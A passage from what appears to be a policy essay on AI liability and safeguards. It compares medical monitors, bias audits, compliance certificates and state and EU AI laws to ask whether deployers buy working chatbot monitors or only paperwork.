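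Deaths around surgery are so rare that none of these trials was large enough to show whether oximeters prevent them, as *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* points out. Cheney reports a rate of 2.7 cardiac arrests per 10,000 anaesthetics in children during the 1990s. At that rate, each half of the Danish trial would have had about three cardiac arrests. Even if oximeters had prevented all of them in one half, the difference could have been due to chance.

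Oximeters probably prevented some disasters, but the evidence is indirect. Claims became less severe, doctors understand how the devices could prevent harm, and in trials staff noticed and treated low blood oxygen sooner. Buyers of an AI monitor that prevented rare catastrophes would also have to rely on indirect evidence that it worked.

### Obstetricians and the fetal monitor

Continuous fetal monitoring, or cardiotocography, records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labour. Doctors hoped to identify babies who were short of oxygen in time to deliver them quickly, and early advocates expected this to eliminate most cerebral palsy. Hospitals adopted it without first running trials because doctors thought it unethical to deny a control group the expected benefits (Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse, 2016, *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section*).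 They began with births they considered risky and soon monitored ordinary ones too.

The trials came later, and Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* reviewed 13 of them, with more than 37,000 women. The table compares continuous monitoring with listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals. A risk ratio of 0.50 means the outcome was half as common with continuous monitoring, and a range that includes 1 means the results are consistent with no difference.

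| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 | Low |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 | Moderate |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 | Low |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 | Low |
| Birth with forceps or suction | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 | Low |

Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* that continuously monitoring 667 women prevents one newborn seizure but leads to 15 additional caesareans. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and obstetric care has changed since, so the trade-off may be different today. Nobody knows how much the prevented seizures matter for children's later health.

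More than 85% of women in labour in the United States still have continuous fetal monitoring, although professional bodies caution against its routine use in low-risk births. De Vries and colleagues spent 121 hours observing a labour ward to find out why. Staff mentioned lawsuits, but also their training, hospital policy, how the ward organised its work and what they believed patients wanted. WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that also found a mixture of legal fear, business reasons and efficiency. Liability helped keep the monitors in use, but hospitals might have kept many of them without it.

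Courts make common practice harder to abandon. In earlier research on malpractice cases, De Vries and colleagues found that judges and juries usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the best evidence. Doctors who followed evidence-based recommendations instead of local custom often lost. The same could happen with AI. If most airlines buy a certificate that does nothing, an airline that buys a good monitor instead may have to explain to a court why it lacks the certificate.

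The legal protection may be partly an illusion. An obstetrician told De Vries and colleagues about a study in which experts read fetal heart tracings and judged the care appropriate. Six months later, the experts read the same tracings after being told that the baby had been harmed, and decided that the doctors should have acted differently. Hindsight can also make a monitor's log count against the deployer, much as correct AI warnings turned mock jurors against a radiologist.

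Having computers read the tracings hasn't solved the problem either. In a trial with 47,062 women, it did not improve results for mothers or babies, and a later meta-analysis of AI interpretation found no improvement for newborns. The problem seems to be the signal itself, since even a consistent reader can't make a reliable diagnosis from it.

### Why the oximeter was the better purchase

An oximeter gives a number that means nearly the same thing in every patient, and when it drops, staff know to check the tube, the gas supply and the patient's breathing, and to give more oxygen. Clinicians can read the same fetal tracing in several ways, and the main response to an alarming one is to deliver the baby at once, often by caesarean.

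The response to an alarm matters because most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose one baby in 500 is in danger, and a monitor detects every such baby but also raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. It will produce about 25 false alarms for each true one. These are a nuisance if each only makes an anaesthetist glance at a tube, but if they can lead to surgery, they may do more harm than the true alarm prevents.

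The airline's chatbot in the insurance example also made one error in 500 answers. A monitor with the same false alarm rate would hold back about 25 correct answers for every wrong one. The monitor is still worth having if an employee can check each held answer against the fare rules in a minute, which makes it similar to an oximeter. An alert that an employer's screening software "may be biased" is more like a fetal tracing, because the recruiter who receives it can't tell whether the software treated the applicant unfairly. Her quickest response may be to ignore the alert or switch the software off.

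Anaesthetists also chose their devices after studying what had injured patients, whereas obstetricians started with the device. Obstetricians believed that lack of oxygen during birth caused most cerebral palsy, a view doctors have since abandoned, so even a perfect monitor would have prevented far fewer cases than they hoped. A deployer could make the same mistake by buying whichever tool is available without first checking which errors lead to complaints.

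### Where the comparison with AI deployers fails

The patient or a health insurer usually pays for the extra tests a doctor orders, and a doctor who charges for each service may earn money from them. An AI deployer pays for its own monitoring. Deployers are therefore less likely than doctors to buy too many expensive safeguards, and more likely to look for the cheapest one that a court will accept. Medicine's record of defensive testing probably overstates the risk of excessive safeguards for AI and understates the risk of minimal ones.

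Doctors also start from a higher level of care than some companies that deploy AI. They have years of training, can lose their licences and see their patients in person, so a small change in legal pressure may have little effect on how they practise. Some companies deploy chatbots without testing them. The first lawsuit in their industry could affect these companies more than a damages cap affects a cardiologist, which is a reason to be more hopeful about liability for AI than studies of tort reform suggest.

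The Closed Claims Project would be harder to copy. Injuries took about five years on average to reach its database, according to Posner. The delay was acceptable because human lungs don't change, but a claim over a chatbot would often reach such a database after the developer had retired the model. Anaesthetists also had a single professional society that could recruit volunteers, persuade insurers to open their files and write a standard. Hospitals, airlines and employers that use AI have no such common body.

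Legal claims would be a less complete record of AI errors than of medical errors. Families have a strong reason to sue over a death or brain damage, but few airline passengers would sue over a chatbot's errors, so a database of their lawsuits would omit nearly all of them.

Deployers can test a monitor quickly, which anaesthetists could not do. An airline whose chatbot answers 100,000 refund questions a year could switch its monitor on for a random half of the conversations and have staff check all the answers against the fare rules. If the chatbot gave two wrong answers per thousand and the monitor stopped 60% of them, about 100 wrong answers would reach passengers in the unmonitored half and about 40 in the monitored half. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The airline's lawyers might object, because the test would leave a record of about 60 errors that the airline could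 have blocked.

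## Audits bought for the paperwork

*Checkbox compliance* means adopting a safeguard for the legal protection or appearance it gives, with little effect on harm. For example, an airline could run a chatbot monitor, ignore its alerts and show a court the invoice as evidence of care, even though it could find out in a few weeks whether the monitor stops wrong answers. If deployers mostly respond to liability this way, premise 5 is false.

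Checkbox compliance can look much like two other failures from outside. One is a weak safeguard adopted in good faith, such as the fetal monitors that obstetricians expected to prevent cerebral palsy. The other is fraud, which involves false documents, such as a report on tests that nobody ran. In checkbox compliance, every document may be true, because the airline did buy a monitor and the monitor did raise alerts. A plaintiff's lawyer can discredit a forged report by proving that it is false, but has to persuade a judge that a genuine one means little.

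### Courts and the policy on file

American employment law offers the best evidence on whether judges check that such documents reflect what a company does. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes ban discrimination without telling employers how to prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that as these measures spread, managers came to see them as compliance, and lawyers then used that idea in court. She called the process *legal endogeneity*, because the organizations a law regulates shape what it means.

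In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the mere presence of antidiscrimination policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, in her case the alleged harasser, and did not protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company had used a rule against employing relatives to deny a woman a promotion. There the court looked at how the company had applied the rule,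 found that it had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study who won. Its estimates imply that each policy a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of at least a partial win by about two-thirds, while each policy a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. An employee with the sample's average chance of such a win, 43%, would fall to about 20% in the first case and 19% in the second. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies unexamined as they examined and approved.

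The study can't prove that the policies caused the wins, because a judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

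Some of the measures worked. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that agreements that made employers answer to a federal agency for hiring and promotion targets brought more women and minorities into management, while diversity training had little effect.

Edelman's theory predicts that AI policies, ethics boards and risk registers will become more valuable in court as more companies adopt them, whether or not they change anything. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this "legitimacy-washing", though it also argues that version numbers, change logs and audit trails make later review possible. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity, because company staff are the first to decide what compliance means. It describes how judges in privacy cases first mentioned companies' policies, then treated them as relevant, and finally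 deferred to them.

Neither work counts court rulings on AI, which are still few. Federal appeals courts showed no deference to employers' policies before 1980, sixteen years after the Civil Rights Act, but deferred in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. If AI cases follow a similar course, judges may question governance documents for some years before they start deferring to them.

### New York's bias audits

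New York City's Local Law 144 shows what employers buy when a law directly requires an audit. It is a regulation, not a liability rule, but it gives employers a similar reason to buy the cheapest acceptable report. The *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool without a bias audit and notice to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Enforcement began in July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

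The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

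The employer also decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Suppose two companies use the same program to score résumés. One interviews everyone who scores above 70, while the other tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than their own reading. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants to the second company can't check how its recruiters really use the score.

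For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers during the law's first four months. The students searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These counts are now three years old, and they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no tool of the kind the law covers, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

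Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit but declined to publish their results. Wright and colleagues suggest that the threat of liability gave employers a reason to hide the results. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost far more than the city's fines, so a lawyer could reasonably advise the client to break the posting rule.

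### What the audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the audits themselves. The team spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so employers did publish some unfavourable results, although nobody knows how many they withheld.

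Many of the audits gave little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer's audit may contain little or none of its own data. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

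Missing data was the most common problem, affecting 83% of audits. The table shows how much it can matter in a hypothetical case where a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 225 of 500 women, and the auditor leaves out another 200 applicants who did not give their sex. It follows Gerchick and colleagues' method, which keeps the men's selection rate at 50% and calculates the lowest possible rate for women.

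| Assumption about the 200 applicants | Women selected | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 225 of 500 | 45% | 0.90 |
| A third were women, none selected | 225 of 567 | 40% | 0.79 |
| All were women, none selected | 225 of 700 | 32% | 0.64 |

Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption, and 28% could if the missing applicants resembled the others. Both figures are limits on what might be true, not estimates of discrimination.

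The measure can also mislead. For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could pass with equal numbers of men and women above the median and almost no women in the top tenth. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. The audit firm Eticas.ai ran into related problems when it automated the city's audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements, metrics and data reliability among the law's weak points.

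Kim and colleagues, whose assurance framework includes interviews with staff, argue that audits in general fall short partly because they focus on a model's outputs. An auditor who studies only the outputs learns little about the organization using the model, such as whether recruiters ever question a score.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to rule-breaking. Much of the rest was honest but weak work by auditors who calculated what the city told them to. If judges likewise accept an audit because it follows a recognised procedure, deployers will buy audits that follow that procedure, including its faults.

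### Enforcement since 2025

The city rarely checked whether the audits were sound. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints to find offenders, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

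The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm business.

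Enforcement may become tougher. The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May 2026 the mayor's office promised the department 180 more staff over three years, according to Documented's *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026). *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

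More inspections would probably persuade more employers to post audits, but the audits wouldn't be more informative unless the city also changed what auditors must measure. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers review their existing audits under privilege, which would help keep any faults out of court.

### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Software companies have a longer history with reports that customers demand and seldom read. A *SOC 2 report* is an accountant's opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. The company describes its own system and chooses its controls, such as a rule that managers review staff access every quarter. A "Type I" report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a "Type II" report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed them over several months, for instance by checking a sample of signed reviews.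 The signatures show that the reviews took place, but not whether anyone read the list of names. The report also doesn't cover whether a chatbot's answers are correct, so an airline could rent a chatbot from a vendor with a clean report and still mislead passengers about refunds.

The company being audited hires and pays the auditor. According to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, its customers rely on the result but rarely request the full report, which can run to 80 pages, and often couldn't judge it if they did. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, similarly describes a gap between such documents and a vendor's actual security. He runs Coverbase, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

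In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold fast, automated certification, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them, and told clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve disputed this and said its reports resembled one another because the industry uses standard templates (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). Several customers, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors.

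The allegations are detailed but unproven. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, presents them as a whistleblower's claims, and *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, by an accountant, says he has not verified them. If they are true, Delve committed fraud, and many of its customers may have been victims rather than willing buyers of empty paperwork.

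Even if reports on different companies are honest and look nearly identical because they come from a template, as Delve says, a customer who reads one learns little about the company it describes.

IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability themselves. That risk could encourage deployers to choose auditors more carefully, but only if someone discovers the flaw. An insurer that relies on a questionnaire would not discover it, nor would a judge who accepted the report unread, as in the earlier example of the worthless certificate.

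### Signs that a monitor works

A court, insurer or customer can ask for evidence that is harder to produce for show. In the earlier examples, the airline's chatbot answered 100,000 refund questions a year and got 200 wrong. Its monitor would catch 120 of the wrong answers and also hold back about 4,990 correct ones, so an employee would have about 5,110 answers to review each year, or 14 a day.

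An audit's result can depend on who chose the tests. A monitor that stops 60% of wrong answers in real use might stop 48 out of 50 in a demonstration if its supplier picks them, because the supplier knows which mistakes it recognises. An insurer or a corporate customer could pick 50 others and slip them into the monitor's queue unannounced. The monitor might then stop only 30, which matches its rate in real use. This also tests whether the employee who reviews the held answers notices that they are wrong.

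The airline should also be able to show that alerts lead to action, measured by how many of the 120 wrong answers the employee corrected before a passenger saw them. Counting opened alerts isn't enough. Almost 98% of the held answers are correct, so an employee who released them all unread would almost always make the right decision but stop no errors.

A working set-up also produces a record of its failures. This monitor misses 80 wrong answers a year, so if the airline's records contain none, nobody has looked. Complaints will reveal only a few. If staff checked a random sample of 5,000 released answers against the fare rules, they would expect to find about four errors. A sample of 500 would usually contain none, so a careless airline could check that few and report a perfect score.

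Finally, the results should change the chatbot. If several errors concern bereavement fares, the airline should have rewritten the instructions, tested them again, or stopped the chatbot from answering questions about those fares. Dated records let an outsider match each change to the errors that prompted it. A year of alerts with no change to the chatbot is a strong sign of checkbox compliance. A Local Law 144 audit requires none of this. The employer hires the auditor and can keep using the tool whatever the audit finds.

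These signs show whether a deployer takes a safeguard seriously, but a safeguard taken seriously may still not reduce harm, as happened with fetal monitors. The airline would still need the randomised test described earlier to measure any reduction in harm.

The record of failures is probably the most revealing sign, because it is the one most likely to hurt the airline in court.

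## Legal rules that reward safeguards

Lawmakers can make companies more willing to record their AI systems' failures, for example by protecting the results of companies' own tests or by penalising companies for missing records. The wording of these rules matters because companies will buy whatever the rules reward, even if that is only paperwork.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or health care. The AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and on 27 April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement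 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

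| Deployer's duty or protection | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | No |
| Check for discrimination | Every year | No |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons and the AI's part in them | The AI's role, within 30 days |
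| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Defence | For companies that find and fix a violation and follow a recognised framework | None |

Under the 2024 act, an employer using software that ranks job applicants would have had good reason to buy a bias test, because it had to check every year that the software was not causing discrimination. It would also have needed a written impact assessment, probably from a law firm or consultant. The assessment had to describe the employer's metrics and its monitoring after launch, but the act set no minimum standard for either. An employer that completed all the required steps gained a *rebuttable presumption* that it had taken reasonable care, meaning a court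 would assume so unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The defence would have made red-teaming more valuable, but only to employers that also followed a risk management framework. The employer had to discover the violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and then fix it. It also had to comply with the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO 42001, or an equivalent. The defence worked only against the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The employer also had to report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

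Under the 2026 act, the same employer mostly needs software that records which version of the program ranked each applicant, a system for sending notices, and staff to review decisions. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the program's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output, which gives the employer a modest reason to ask its vendor for explanation tools. But the employer could meet all these requirements while its program consistently ranked older applicants too low.

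The main pressure to fix that problem would still come from existing discrimination law. The 2026 act divides fault between developer and deployer and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. An employer that tested the program and corrected it should therefore bear less of the blame than one that only sent the notices. Removing the framework defence made little difference to employers in these suits, because the defence never applied to them.

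Public enforcement will probably be light. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. A company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the act can lose that grace period, so ignoring an internal warning could lead to financial penalties.

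Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that draft rules published in August would set out what meaningful human review requires. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that the promise isn't binding. He expected the final rules to be published only shortly before the start date.

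Neither Colorado law covers refund decisions, so neither regulates the accuracy of an airline's refund chatbot. The 2026 act also exempts most hospitals from its main duties unless they use AI in hiring.

### The Texas defence

Texas gives companies a stronger reason to test, but for a much narrower kind of violation. Its AI act, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the aim of inciting self-harm, violence or crime. Under the act, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers the violation through testing, through following state agencies' guidelines or through feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred.

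The fourth way to qualify is through an internal review, and lawyers disagree about what it requires. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with a recognised risk framework as a separate protection. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition of the defence. The law's text supports a version of the second reading, in which complying with the framework protects a company only if it found the violation through its own review.

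A company can also qualify by doing very little. Feedback includes complaints, so an employer that never tests its software could qualify by discovering a violation through an applicant's complaint. The clause does not require the company to fix what it finds, although the attorney general must separately give it 60 days to do so before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

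Few ordinary deployers are likely to need the defence. A test may show that a program rejects too many older applicants, but under the Texas act an unequal result does not by itself prove intent. Those applicants can't sue under the act, and the defence does not protect the employer from a federal discrimination suit, which is the greater risk.

### Monitoring and logs under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act directly requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who qualifies for a loan, to monitor how those systems work. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. If they have reason to think that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep any system logs they control for at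 least six months.

A deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Refund chatbots are not high-risk, so these duties would not apply to the airline.

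Employers will find the logging duty easy to meet, since storing six months of logs costs far less than the fine. But six months is short for a legal dispute. The tribunal in Moffatt ruled fifteen months after the conversation with Air Canada's chatbot, when the six-month minimum would already have ended. Colorado's three-year minimum would have been long enough. The duty also covers only logs under the deployer's control, and vendors often hold the logs instead.

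The monitoring duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell employers to check the software's selection rates for men and women every month, an employer that never does so is plainly at fault, but a regulator would find it hard to prove a breach if they recommend only "appropriate oversight". The act therefore creates some demand for monitoring, but the quality of that monitoring may depend on a provider that would rather not burden its customers.

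### Federal proposals

Congress could override the state laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks this one has complicated matters for companies in Colorado.

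In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado act to start on time (*A view from DC*, 2026). In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor promised that state agencies would act to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law stopped states from enforcing AI rules.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions, and Congress has passed neither. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The professionals would remain liable, so hospitals and law firms would have more reason to check an AI system's output. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective AI systems much as they sue over other defective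 products. It would hold deployers liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Developers would have more reason to test their models, and many deployers would have less reason to buy monitoring tools.

A deployer may reasonably postpone a purchase that only a state AI law makes worthwhile while Congress could still override that law.

### One chatbot under seven rules

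The table uses the invented chatbot company from the cost example to show how each kind of rule would affect what deployers buy. The company's chatbot causes $500,000 of harm a year. The company can buy a $60,000 monitor that prevents 60% of the harm, or a $10,000 certificate that prevents none but halves what the company pays claimants. The table assumes that, without a certificate, 30% of the harm leads to successful claims.

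| Rule | Company's cheapest choice | Company's total cost | Harm to customers | Harm nobody compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts trust the certificate | Certificate | $85,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 |
| Full protection for adopting a framework | Framework paperwork | $10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Full protection for a monitor that passes a test | Monitor and test | $70,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
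| Strict liability | Monitor | $120,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Presumption of fault if logs are missing | Logging software and certificate | $90,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 |
| Privilege for self-testing | Certificate | $85,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 |
| Auditors pay 8% of the harm done by systems they certify | Monitor and certificate | $116,000 | $200,000 | $154,000 |

The extra prices are assumptions: $10,000 for the framework paperwork, $10,000 for the monitor's test and $5,000 for the logging software.

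### Protection for adopting a framework

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it has taken listed steps. Its main advantage is certainty, because a company that can't tell what a court will require can follow the published list. Small companies without legal staff would benefit most. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence of this kind in data breach suits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework.

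The company may do only what is on the list. If the framework requires a policy, a risk register and a named manager, the chatbot company can meet it without preventing any wrong answers. Its customers would be worse off than they are with the certificate, because they could no longer recover anything. The company would choose the framework even if the paperwork cost $80,000, more than the monitor costs.

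A rebuttable presumption does less damage, because customers can still try to prove that the company was careless. The monitor is worth buying only if customers overcome the presumption often enough that the paperwork cuts payouts by less than a third. California considered a rule of this kind and dropped it. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version gave developers a presumption of reasonable care in injury suits if a private body approved by the state had certified their model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the body would have had to certify "heightened care" and withdraw certification from models that no longer met its requirements.

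### Protection for safeguards that work

Lawmakers could instead protect a company only if it shows that its safeguard prevents harm. One of California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, comes close. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses using AI to make significant decisions without human involvement must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer whose tool qualifies therefore avoids the cost of running a second hiring process.

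Proving that a chatbot monitor works would be harder, because errors are rare. The hypothetical chatbot makes 100 errors per million conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 ordinary conversations to find one. An outside tester could check the monitor much more cheaply by planting 100 wrong answers in its queue without warning and requiring it to stop at least 50. A monitor that stops 60% of errors would pass about 98 times in 100, while one that stops 40% would pass about 3 times in 100. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones.

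The test also has to be cheap enough to repeat, because models and customers' questions change. At $10,000 a test, the monitor and two tests a year would cost the company $80,000, less than the $85,000 it would pay with the certificate. A third test would raise the total to $90,000, and the company would go back to the certificate. Lawmakers who wanted quarterly tests would also have to stop courts from giving weight to the certificate.

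If a rule freed companies from all liability once their monitor met a set standard, they would have little reason to exceed it. A company that met the standard by stopping 60% of errors would gain nothing in court by stopping 90%. Customers would also lose their claims over errors that the monitor missed. Limiting the protection to punitive damages, or to part of the payout, would leave companies some reason to improve.

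### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a certificate showing that a company took care is no defense, so the company buys a monitoring tool to prevent harm instead. An ignored alert would also matter less in court, because the customer would not need to prove carelessness. The company would therefore have less reason to avoid keeping records.

The company still wouldn't buy the monitor if less than 20% of the harm led to successful claims. It might also try to pay less in other ways, such as through contract terms that discourage claims. Lawmakers would have to void those terms, as Colorado did with some indemnities. Even a careful company would pay for errors that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and it might withdraw a chatbot that helps far more people than it harms. The EU's new product liability rules would not cover purely financial losses like these.

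Strict liability seems best suited to serious physical injuries, where victims have strong reasons to claim and courts find it hard to judge what a developer or hospital should have done. It is least promising for small errors about refunds.

### Missing logs and protected tests

If courts presumed fault when logs were missing, companies would no longer gain by deleting records. Suppose this presumption raised the share of harm leading to successful claims from 30% to 45% for a company without logs. The invented company would then buy the logging software, which records wrong answers but doesn't stop them, and would still choose the certificate over the monitor.

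Logs could still increase demand for the monitor indirectly, because judges could learn from them how little the certificate does. If the certificate then cut payouts by a quarter instead of a half, the monitor would save the company $67,500 and be worth buying again. The drawbacks are that stored conversations contain personal information, a small company may lose its records by accident, and the vendor may hold the records instead of the company. A fair rule would let a company rebut the presumption with other evidence and require vendors to hand over the logs.

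A privilege for self-testing keeps a company's test results out of court so that it is not afraid to test. Under US fair-lending rules, if a lender sends testers who pose as borrowers to find out whether its staff discriminate, the results are generally privileged, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation. The privilege does not cover ordinary loan files. Under a similar rule, an airline could keep the results of tests with planted errors confidential but would have to hand over its real conversations with passengers.

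If no certificate is available, this privilege could preserve the hypothetical company's gain from the monitor, which damaging records might otherwise wipe out. The monitor is still a bad buy when the certificate is available. A broad privilege would also let a company hide its knowledge of a dangerous fault from the people it injured, so the requirement to fix faults is essential.

### Accreditation and liability for auditors

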